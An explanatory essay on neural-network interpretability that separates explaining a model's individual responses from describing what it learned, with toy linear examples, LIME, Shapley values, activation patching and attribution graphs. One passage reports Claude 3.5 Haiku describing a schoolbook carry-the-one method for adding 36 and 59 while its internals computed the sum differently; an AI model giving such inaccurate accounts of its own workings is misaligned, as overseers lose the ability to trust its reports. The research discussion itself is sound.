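# Explaining a Model's Responses and Describing What It Learned from Data

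## Two questions one can ask about a trained network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its designers write the code that does the arithmetic, but not the rules that connect inputs with outputs. A training procedure finds those rules by adjusting a large set of numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A network can therefore work very well even though nobody, including its builders, can say what it learned from the examples or why it gave a particular answer.

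A hospital might want to know why a network flagged one patient's scan. It might also want to know what the network learned from the thousands of scans in its training data, though much of what it learned may have no bearing on this patient. A response explanation is an answer to why a trained network gave a particular output for a particular input. The network's learned content is the regularities, features or rules it acquired in training, whether or not a given response draws on them. Research on both is called interpretability or explainable AI, and it is easy to mistake a method that supplies one for a method that supplies the other.

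### Parameters, activations and training

A network consists of layers of simple units, loosely called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the result on, usually after a simple step such as replacing negative sums with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. They stay the same for every input once training ends, and together with the code they make up the whole network. The activations are the numbers that the inner layers compute while processing an input. They change from one input to the next, so a saved set of activations is a record of a single run.

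Training starts from initial parameters, often small random numbers. The procedure runs the network on examples, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the outputs are from the targets, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats until the loss stops falling or the developers stop it. The learning process is the full sequence of updates from the initial network to the trained one.

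Developers train large models in stages. During pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio over weeks or months. Fine-tuning then trains the model on additional data, such as a large set of radiological images, to adapt it to a task or make it more useful in general. Fine-tuning normally changes the model's parameters, whereas typing a question into a chatbot changes only its activations.

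### Three things called a feature

The word "feature" has at least three senses, and writers switch between them. In traditional machine learning, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes, a feature is an attribute taken directly from the input data. A plainer name is "input variable", such as the brightness of one pixel or one column in a table of loan applicants. A data feature is a property of the data that helps to predict the target, even if no one has named it. An internal feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that varies with some property of the input.

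*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes image classifiers that told wolves from huskies mainly by the snow in the picture. The input variables are pixels. Snow is a data feature because the wolves in the training pictures tended to stand in it, so it would have predicted wolves in those pictures even if nobody had trained a network on them. If some direction in a classifier's activations grows with the amount of snow, that direction is an internal feature.

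Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace much of the confusion to a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely draw between the vehicle of a representation (the thing inside the system that carries the information) and its content (what the information is about). The distinction separates research on which properties of the world models come to represent from research on what kind of internal object represents them. Definitions of a feature have sometimes described the content and sometimes the vehicle. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considered three working definitions, all of which concern the input: any function of the input, an interpretable property of the input, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. By contrast, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*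 (2026) lists neurons, directions in activation space and entries in a learned dictionary, which are all parts of the model. Barez and colleagues count a structure in the activations as a feature only if it also has a causal effect on behaviour related to the concept. The weaker sense given above is more convenient here because it leaves open whether the network uses the direction.

Researchers look for internal features mainly with two tools, probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers choose the property before they train a probe, but they have to work out what each of a sparse autoencoder's directions stands for, if anything, after it has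 learned them.

### Two networks that fit the same data

A small example shows the difference between the two questions. Each input is a pair of numbers. The network multiplies the first number by a weight w₁ and the second by a weight w₂, then adds the results. It has no hidden layer, and the two weights are its only parameters. The training set contains two inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the target is always the first number of the pair, so the targets are 1 and −1.

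| | Weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (−1, −1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Network B | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both networks fit the training data perfectly, but they give different outputs for the new input (1, −1). Any two weights that add up to 1, such as (3, −2), also fit perfectly, because the training data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2024) shows that every best fit of a linear model like this one is one particular solution plus some change to the weights that doesn't affect the training outputs. Here, that change adds to one weight the same amount it subtracts from the other.

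Gradient descent nevertheless ends at one particular fit. Taking half the sum of the squared errors as the loss gives (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The two numbers in each training input are equal, so the slope of this loss is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) for both weights, and every step changes them by the same amount. From (0, 0), with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.2, 0.2), then (0.32, 0.32), then (0.392, 0.392), approaching (0.5, 0.5), which is network A. Of all the perfect fits, network A has the smallest sum of squared weights, 0.5 compared with 1 for network B. Lafon and Thomas prove that gradient descent from zero finds this smallest fit whenever there are fewer examples than weights and the examples are linearly independent. The second example here mirrors the first, so their theorem as stated does not cover this case, but the direct calculation gives the same result.

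If training starts from (0.5, −0.5) instead, the initial network also outputs 0 on both training inputs. Its errors and step sizes are therefore the same as before, and the loss follows the same curve. The weights end at (1, 0), which is network B. Training doesn't change the difference of 1 between the starting weights, because the data don't constrain it. An engineer who watched only the training loss could not tell the two runs apart.

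Something similar happens in networks of practical size. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) cites a study by D'Amour and colleagues of models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The models performed about equally well on familiar data but very differently on new kinds of data.

The input (1, −1) now allows three questions.

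One question is why the network gave a particular output. In network A, the first number contributes 0.5 and the second contributes −0.5, so they cancel. In network B, the first number contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. Dividing an output among the parts of the input in this way is called attribution. General methods, such as Shapley values, do this for networks where the division is less obvious.

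One can ask what a network learned. Network A learned to output the average of the two numbers, and network B learned to output the first and ignore the second. These descriptions hold for every input, including (1, 1), where both networks output 1 and an accuracy test would not distinguish them.

One question is how training produced the network. Training produced Network A because the two numbers always moved together in the data and both weights started at the same value. For training to produce Network B, the first weight had to start higher than the second. The explanation depends on the data, the update rule and the starting weights, none of which appears in a description of what the finished network computes.

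Describing the training data is also separate from describing the network. In the training set, the first number, the second number and their average each predict the target perfectly, so all three are data features. A list of these features would not reveal which network training produced, because network A relies on both numbers and network B relies on only one. Likewise, taking network B apart would not reveal that the second number predicted the target just as well.

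Even the judgement that network A gets (1, −1) wrong depends on information from outside the training set, namely our stipulation that the target is the first number. If the target were the second number, the two training examples would not change, but the right output for (1, −1) would be −1, and both networks would get it wrong.

Samek and Müller report a real case in which the winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image recognition competition identified horses partly by a copyright watermark on many of the horse pictures. The organisers and participants had not noticed the watermarks for years. Any method could have used the watermarks in the data, but it took an analysis of this particular classifier to show that it had done so.

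### Early statements of the split

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) distinguished explanations of how a deep network processes data from explanations of how it represents data. Explanations of processing show why a particular input leads to a particular output. The paper compares them to explaining a program's execution trace, the record of steps in one run. Explanations of representation show what information the network contains, which the paper compares to explaining a program's internal data structures. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture, so explaining its processing requires drastic simplification, either with a simpler stand-in model or with a map of the regions of the picture that mattered most. Researchers who study representation examine whole layers, single units, or directions that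 combine many units.

Gilpin and colleagues also had a third class, for systems designed to be easier to explain, but none for the learning process. Their question about representation is similar to the question about learned content but not the same, since activations also carry information that comes straight from the input rather than from training.

A year later Samek and Müller distinguished four types of explanation. Some explain learned representations, for example by generating a typical image of what a network has learned to treat as a car. Others explain individual predictions, often with a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most. Explanations of model behaviour look for general strategies, and explanations by representative examples identify training examples that help explain the data and its influence on the model. This division is finer, and it also shows that many explanations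 of individual responses, taken together, can reveal what a model learned. The work on the horse classifier began with heatmaps for individual pictures and sorted them into clusters, which revealed four strategies. One detected horse and rider, one detected hurdles and other surroundings, and two detected the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

A more common division in explainable AI is between local and global explanations. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), a review of more than 50 surveys of the field, defines a local explanation as one of an individual decision and a global explanation as one of the model and its logic as a whole. This comes close to the split between responses and learned content, but it sorts explanations by how much of the model's behaviour they cover rather than by whether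 they explain where that behaviour came from.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast asking why a model did something on a given input with asking why it developed the behaviour at all. They regard the first question as useful to companies but of limited scientific value. The two-weight example gives them some support, since no account of network A's output on (1, −1) includes the fact that the weights started at zero. But it also suggests that they move rather quickly from explaining responses to explaining origins, because one can establish that network A averages its inputs without knowing anything about its training.

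The older distinction between a model's responses and what it learned is still in use. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim argues that many current methods make a network's computation more visible but leave the structure it learned largely unresolved. Gim builds on the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between how-opacity, which is not knowing how a network changes its function in response to data, and what-opacity, which is not knowing what it learned.

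### Who needs which answer

Suppose the two numbers describe loan applicants. The first is 1 if the applicant repaid earlier loans and −1 if not. The second is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain district and −1 if not. An output of 1 means approval. In the training data, the applicants who repaid were exactly those who lived in the district. An applicant who repaid earlier loans but lives outside the district is the input (1, −1), and network A does not approve the loan.

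This applicant needs a response explanation. Knowing that the address cancelled out the repayment record is enough to contest the decision. Samek and Müller note that under the European Union's data protection law, a person turned down by a bank's system should in principle be able to find out why, but in 2019 they thought it unclear how this requirement would work in practice.

An auditor has to know whether the network relies on the address for any applicant, including future ones. Checking decisions on people like those in the training data would not help, because networks A and B agree on all of them. The auditor could try unusual applicants, which would quickly give an answer for a network with two inputs. But nobody can try every input to a large model, and Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. So an auditor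 has reason to want a description of what the network learned. Samek and Müller likewise expect hospitals and drug regulators to care less about individual patients than about the patterns a system has extracted from many.

A scientist may care less about the loans or the network than about why people repay. Samek and Müller note that in the sciences the pattern a model uses is often more important than its prediction, because it may reveal a mechanism. But even a complete account of network A would be a poor guide to why people repay. It would show address and repayment record with equal weight, which results from the weights starting at zero and the training set having no applicants whose address and repayment record suggest different outcomes. The scientist would need data on such applicants to find out whether the address matters.

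## Explaining why a model gave a particular response

Network A averages its two inputs, so it outputs 0 for the loan applicant with the input (1, −1). The explanation for the 0 depends on which other output we compare it with. The output is 0 rather than 1 because the second input, which represents the address, is −1 rather than 1, and it is 0 rather than −1 because the first input, which represents the repayment record, is 1 rather than −1. Both explanations are true, but only the one about the address helps an applicant who wants the loan.

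A response explanation is therefore contrastive, meaning that it compares one output for one input with some alternative. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, call the contrast counterfactual if the alternative did not happen (why did the network refuse this application instead of approving it?) and bifactual if it did (why did it refuse this one and approve the neighbour's?). They also distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. An account of how the address cancelled out the repayment record explains the refusal without giving any reason to think it was right.

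### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward developed an influential account, usually called interventionist, of what makes such an answer an explanation. On this account, an explanation gives a general rule that links changes in a variable to changes in the outcome, along with the variable's actual value. The rule must yield the actual outcome. It must also correctly yield a different outcome for at least one intervention, which is a change to the variable that leaves the other causes of the outcome alone. "The output is half the sum of the two numbers, and the numbers were 1 and −1" passes this test for network A.

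Neural networks are unusually good subjects for this kind of explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can intervene at any point in a network, as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment exactly. Yet some popular methods fall short of the standard, such as heatmaps, which mark the pixels that mattered but give no rule for how the output would change if those pixels did. A heatmap can still expose a fault when it is enough to know where the classifier's evidence lies, as it was with the copyright watermark in the horse pictures.

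Among explanations that pass Woodward's minimal test, one is deeper than another if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose someone has trained a pigeon to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it correctly implies that the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card. But an explanation can be too abstract. If the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin, "because something stimulated it" covers even more cases, but only by including causes that had nothing to do with this peck. The best variable is as abstract as possible without including irrelevant causes.

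Depth also depends on accuracy and on breadth, the range of cases a rule covers. A complete table of a network's inputs and outputs would be perfectly accurate but shallow, because its variables would be single pixels or words and it would apply only to that network. The rule "classifiers pick up whatever background appears with the animal in the training pictures" is much rougher, but it covers many networks and lets us guess how different training pictures would have changed the response.

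### Varying the input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input with a second model simple enough to read. It doesn't need access to the first model's parameters. To explain how a classifier labelled an online post, LIME makes thousands of copies of the post, deletes a random selection of words from each, and records the classifier's output for every copy. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original post and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. It then picks a small number of words and fits a linear model to the recorded outputs by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors. The coefficients of the chosen words are the explanation.

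Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not trained on. For one post, the words with high coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Explaining this one response thus revealed a data feature that would be useless elsewhere, but establishing how the word was associated with the class required counting training examples.

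The linear model is a rule that covers altered inputs, so LIME supplies the kind of generalisation that Woodward's account requires, at least near the original input. What LIME can explain depends on how the inputs are altered. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which can't be explained by removing patches because sepia tone is a property of the whole image. And if a model's output curves sharply even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it to the user along with the explanation. Even if the fit is good there, the linear model may not hold for more distant inputs, since a word that matters for one post may not matter for most others.

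A counterfactual explanation is simpler because it just gives the applicant a changed input that would have produced the desired output, preferably one close to the original. For the applicant with (1, −1), the obvious candidate is (1, 1), the same person living in the district. The closest input by Euclidean distance for which network A outputs 1 is (2, 0), but that is implausible because it describes someone who has repaid twice over and lives halfway inside the district. Whoever sets up the search therefore has to decide which inputs are plausible and limit the search to those.

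A correct counterfactual can also fail to show which rule the network uses. "With an address in the district, the output would have been 1" is true of both network A and a network with weights (0, 1), which ignores repayment. An applicant who hears only this does not learn whether years of repaying loans affected the output.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In attribution, the M input variables take the place of the players. Let v(S) be the output one would expect if one knew only the variables in the set S. The Shapley value of variable i is

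φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all M! orders in which the variables could become known, and S is the set of variables that come before i in each order. So φᵢ is the average change in the expected output when variable i becomes known. The Shapley values add up to the actual output minus the average output, so the method addresses why the model gave this output rather than the average one.

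The formula does not specify how to handle unknown variables. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two main choices. The interventional version fixes the known variables and draws the unknown ones from the data regardless of the known values. The observational version draws the unknown variables only from cases that match the known values.

Network A and network B, which copies the first number, both output 1 for the input (1, 1). The data are the two training inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), in equal parts. If we know only that the first number is 1, the interventional version treats the second as equally likely to be 1 or −1. Network A's expected output is then the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5, while network B still outputs 1. The observational version sets the second number to 1, because no training input combines 1 with −1, so both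 networks output 1.

| Known | Interventional, A | Interventional, B | Observational, A | Observational, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First number | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second number | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Two variables can be learned in only two orders. In the interventional version for network A, learning the first number raises the expected output from 0 to 0.5 if it is learned before the second, and from 0.5 to 1 if it is learned after it, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. For network B, learning the first number raises the expected output by 1 in both orders, so its Shapley value is 1. In the observational version, whichever number is learned first accounts for the whole increase and the other adds nothing, so each gets half.

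The interventional values reflect the difference between the two networks only because the calculation includes (1, −1), an input that never occurs in the data. For any linear model, Chen and colleagues give the interventional value as the variable's weight times its distance from its mean, so here each value equals the variable's weight. The observational calculation for (1, 1) uses only inputs that occur in the training data, where A and B always agree, so it gives the same values for both networks.

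### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disagreed about which version to use. Chen and colleagues report that Janzing and colleagues, as well as Sundararajan and Najmi, objected to the observational version because it can give credit to a variable that doesn't affect the model's output. For example, Network B's output doesn't depend on the address. For the applicant with (1, −1), it outputs 1, but the observational values are 1.5 for the repayment record and −0.5 for the address. An applicant who read them would wrongly conclude that the address had counted against the application. Frye and colleagues objected to the interventional version because it tests models on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues considered the existence of two versions a serious problem for any use of Shapley values in attribution.

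Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on whether the purpose is to explain the model or the data. Using records from a peer-to-peer lender, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's variables by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the observational one. In a second test, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

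The loan test was bound to favour the interventional version because it set variables to their average and watched the model's output, which is close to what interventional values measure. This is fine if the applicant wants to know how to change this particular model's output. The gene test is more informative because the right answer came from the simulation rather than from either method. But Chen and colleagues could get a similar benefit without changing the attribution method, by fitting a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop.

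An explanation can be true to the data without describing what a network learned. The observational values for (1, 1) are the same for networks A and B, although the two learned different rules. Those values also don't show which number matters in the world, because they split the credit between two numbers that always agree in the data. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index, and the observational version still gave that variable credit because it correlates with variables the model did use, such as waist circumference. They suggest this could help check whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive variable that its developers left out. To explain the model itself, they recommend the interventional version.

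### Changing activations

LIME and Shapley values rely on changing the input, whereas activation patching changes the network's activations partway through a run. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate patching with the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". A researcher runs a language model on the Rome prompt and saves the activation at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. The researcher then runs the model on the Paris prompt, replaces the activation at the same layer and token with the saved one, and lets the run continue. If the answer changes from France to Italy, that activation carried information about the city, and the model used it. If the answer remains France, the model did not depend on that activation alone. Repeating the experiment at other layers and tokens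 shows where the network carries this information.

Patching comes close to what Woodward means by an intervention, because it sets one variable directly and leaves everything that does not depend on it unchanged. The Rome prompt supplies the contrast. But the patched run mixes Paris and Rome in a way that might never arise from an ordinary prompt, a problem similar to that of interventional Shapley values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports a warning from Makelov and colleagues that interventions on activations can switch on dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations found this way still allow researchers to predict and control the output. That is a good reply for anyone who wants control, but it doesn't establish which pathway the model used without the intervention.

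### Attribution graphs

Patching can show that a place in the network matters without showing how the steps fit together. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method for drawing the steps as a diagram called an attribution graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024.

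A language model of this type alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process each token separately. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the method replaces the neurons with a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. Anthropic's researchers trained it to approximate the neurons' output using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts in which it was active.

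For a given prompt, the researchers keep the attention patterns from the original model's run and add error nodes, which correct for the difference between the substitute's activations and the original's. Software then computes the direct effects. For example, the package *circuit-tracer* computes the effect of each active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and on the possible outputs. The researchers prune the minor connections and group related features by hand. The resulting graph describes the substitute model and provides a hypothesis about the original.

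Researchers test such a hypothesis by intervening on the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output became "Sacramento". Swapping the state features should not have had this effect if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, so the result is strong evidence that an intermediate step about the state influences the answer.

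### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how the same model answers 36 + 59. Their graph contained two parallel paths. One approximated the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other computed only the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The two paths then combined to give 95.

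The researchers asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph for the answer contained no sign of it. The researchers found the same set of features when they traced the 95 in this longer conversation, so the question had not prompted a different calculation. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition and learning to add in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add because gradient descent favoured whatever internal method gave correct sums.

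The last-digit feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, when the model had to predict the minute a measurement ended, and in citations of journal articles. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. An explanation of 36 + 59 that cites this feature is therefore fairly deep in Woodward's sense, because the same rule also gives correct results for prompts that do not look like sums.

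The addition case is a problem for the view that an explanation succeeds if it gives people the right expectations. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the picture it gives its audience is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system's behaviour do not contradict it, even if the picture is incorrect. Someone who believed the story about carrying the 1 would expect correct sums, and nothing would contradict that belief as long as the model added correctly. But they would wrongly predict the effects of interventions, such as suppressing the feature for sums near 92.

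One could try to train models to explain themselves better. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, to describe its own internal features and to predict the results of patching its activations or deleting parts of its prompt. They scored some descriptions by how well the descriptions predicted where in a text a pattern of activation would be strong. On a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation, the model's descriptions of activations unlike those in its training scored about 50. The best version of a related model with almost nine times as many parameters scored 34 on the same activations. So access to its own internals seems to have given the smaller model an advantage. But the training answers came from existing interpretability methods, and a model trained on those answers will also learn the methods' mistakes.

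Those methods still have large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. The substitute model can also produce the right output through a mechanism that the original doesn't have, which they call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Some of their interventions could not have detected this, because the procedure holds certain activations at fixed values and so guarantees part of the predicted result. They consider effects on the model's final output the best evidence, and the account of addition has such evidence in the intervention that changed the output to 1998.

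Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a generalised helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily forward. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating these helices, much as one adds times on a clock face. This account and the one of Claude 3.5 Haiku may partly describe similar patterns in different terms, since position around the circle tracks something like the last digit and distance forward tracks rough size, but confirming this would require a comparison on the same model.

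### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues investigated whether more than one explanation of a network could pass every available test, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The task was to find which series of simple logical steps, such as "and" and "or", the network carries out, and where in the network it does so.

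The researchers began by looking for circuits, which are parts of a network that connect its inputs to its output. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them gave the correct output every time. The units in each of these circuits could be read as logical steps in about 536 different ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 candidate explanations. They then worked in the other direction, starting with just two logical procedures for computing "exclusive or" and searching the network for groups of units whose activations could stand for the intermediate steps. They tested each candidate by changing a step in the procedure, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking that both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

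The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from procedures. The search that started from procedures found exactly one match in fewer than 2% of the networks. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

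It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, which learn far more varied tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject a circuit. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which make identical predictions, and someone who wants only to predict or steer a network may also accept several explanations.

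Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less willing to accept rival explanations. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps of the explanation also match the model's activations layer by layer. They argue that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structure. Requiring explanatory faithfulness would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits, because removing the rest of the network can change the activations of the units that remain. It is less clear that it would rule out the 159 matches, since Méloux and colleagues had already tested those against the network's own activations. Arriving at a single explanation would therefore require a stricter rule for matching activations to steps, and the two papers do not agree on what that rule should be.

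### When methods disagree

Attribution methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ranked the input variables identically. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a variable to be absent or which altered inputs count as nearby. For example, the two versions of Shapley values are certain to agree only if the input variables are independent of one another. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy all of a certain short list of reasonable requirements. The survey concludes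 that every method depends on assumptions, which researchers should report with the scores.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose using consistency to judge whether an explanation is reliable when there is no correct answer to compare it with. They check for consistency in two stages. The first tests explanation method robustness, which requires each method to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases, with at most rare exceptions. A case here is an input paired with its output. The second stage tests explanatory robustness, and makes sense only once each method has passed the first. It requires different methods with the same goal to give similar explanations for the same case, and different explanations when the cases differ.

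Several popular explanation methods fail. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which most heatmap methods produced very similar maps for trained networks and for untrained ones with random weights. In another study, adding a constant to every input changed the heatmaps even though the network's predictions stayed the same. In some comparisons, LIME and Shapley values rarely agreed. The result for untrained networks is the most damaging, because a map that looks the same before and after training can hardly depend on what the network learned.

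Schuster and Boge present the criteria as necessary for trust and acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong. They leave the question of how often explanations that pass are also correct to future experiments. The criteria also depend on what counts as similar. Networks A and B give the same outputs on the training data, so if similarity is judged by those outputs, the criteria would require the same explanation for both. Interventional Shapley values would then fail because they correctly reflect the difference in weights. If the comparison also includes (1, −1), A and B count as different, and the observational values for (1, 1) fail instead because they are the same for both.

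## What it means to say that a model has learned something

Someone who says that a model has learned X may mean that its outputs fit X, that its activations encode X, that it uses X to produce its outputs, or that it tends to generalise in line with X when trained on a new task. Some of these can be true while others are false, even in a very small network.

Suppose network B has a hidden layer with two units. One unit copies the repayment record and the other copies the address, and the output adds them with a weight of 1 on the repayment record and 0 on the address. The network still approves exactly the applicants who repaid earlier loans.

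The network's outputs fit the rule "approve people who repaid" for every possible applicant, although on the training data they fit "approve people who live in the district" equally well. Even a perfect fit on all inputs would not show how the network gets its answers, because a stored table of the right answers would fit just as well.

A probe could read the address from the second unit's activation without error, but it would be strange to say that training taught the network where applicants live. The second unit only passes on part of the input, and a hidden layer with random weights would almost certainly preserve the same information.

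The network uses the repayment record but not the address, since changing the second unit never changes the output. This is a better reason to say that it learned to use the repayment record, though it might not do so in a new task.

To see why, suppose we fine-tune the network on one new example, the input (1, 1) with a target of 2, which is correct if the new task is to output twice the first number. We hold the hidden layer fixed, so only the two output weights change. Both hidden units have the value 1, so gradient descent raises both weights equally, from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). For the input (1, −1), the network now outputs 1, although the right answer is 2. Fine-tuning has made it use the address, which it did not do before.

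### When an internal state represents something

Machine learning researchers often call any activations between input and output a representation. On that usage, the second hidden unit represents the address. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that so loose a usage explains very little, and proposes four conditions. A state R of a system S represents a feature z if:

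- R carries information about z;
- S can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z;
- R plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Information here means mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z). H(R) is the entropy of R, which measures how surprising its value is on average, and H(R|z) is the average surprise that remains once z is known. If half of all applicants live in the district, the entropy of the second hidden unit is 1 bit. Knowing the address removes all the surprise, so the unit carries 1 bit of information about the address.

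An object can carry information about something without representing that thing. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available where it was printed. A person navigating by the map exploits the information about the streets to choose turns, but not the information about the ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Using the map to mop up milk would not exploit any of the information it carries.

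The second hidden unit meets only the condition about information, because its output weight is 0 and so nothing it carries can affect the network's behaviour. This does not prove that the unit fails to represent the address, because Yetman holds that the four conditions together are sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary.

Behaviour is robust if it would persist through small changes in circumstances, including changes that never occur. Robust behaviour can be unsuccessful. Someone who always holds a map upside down will reliably get lost, even though the map still represents the streets. Similarly, a language model instructed to lie needs information about which answer is right to give the wrong one every time.

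Yetman's conditions require more than encoding. They are close to what "used" means here, but they add robustness. They do not require the system to carry anything over to a new task after further training.

### Probes and their controls

A high probe score means that a property can be recovered from the activations. Barez and colleagues class this as correlational evidence, which is weaker than evidence about what the model's computation depends on. Researchers have also worried that the probe might learn to compute the property itself.

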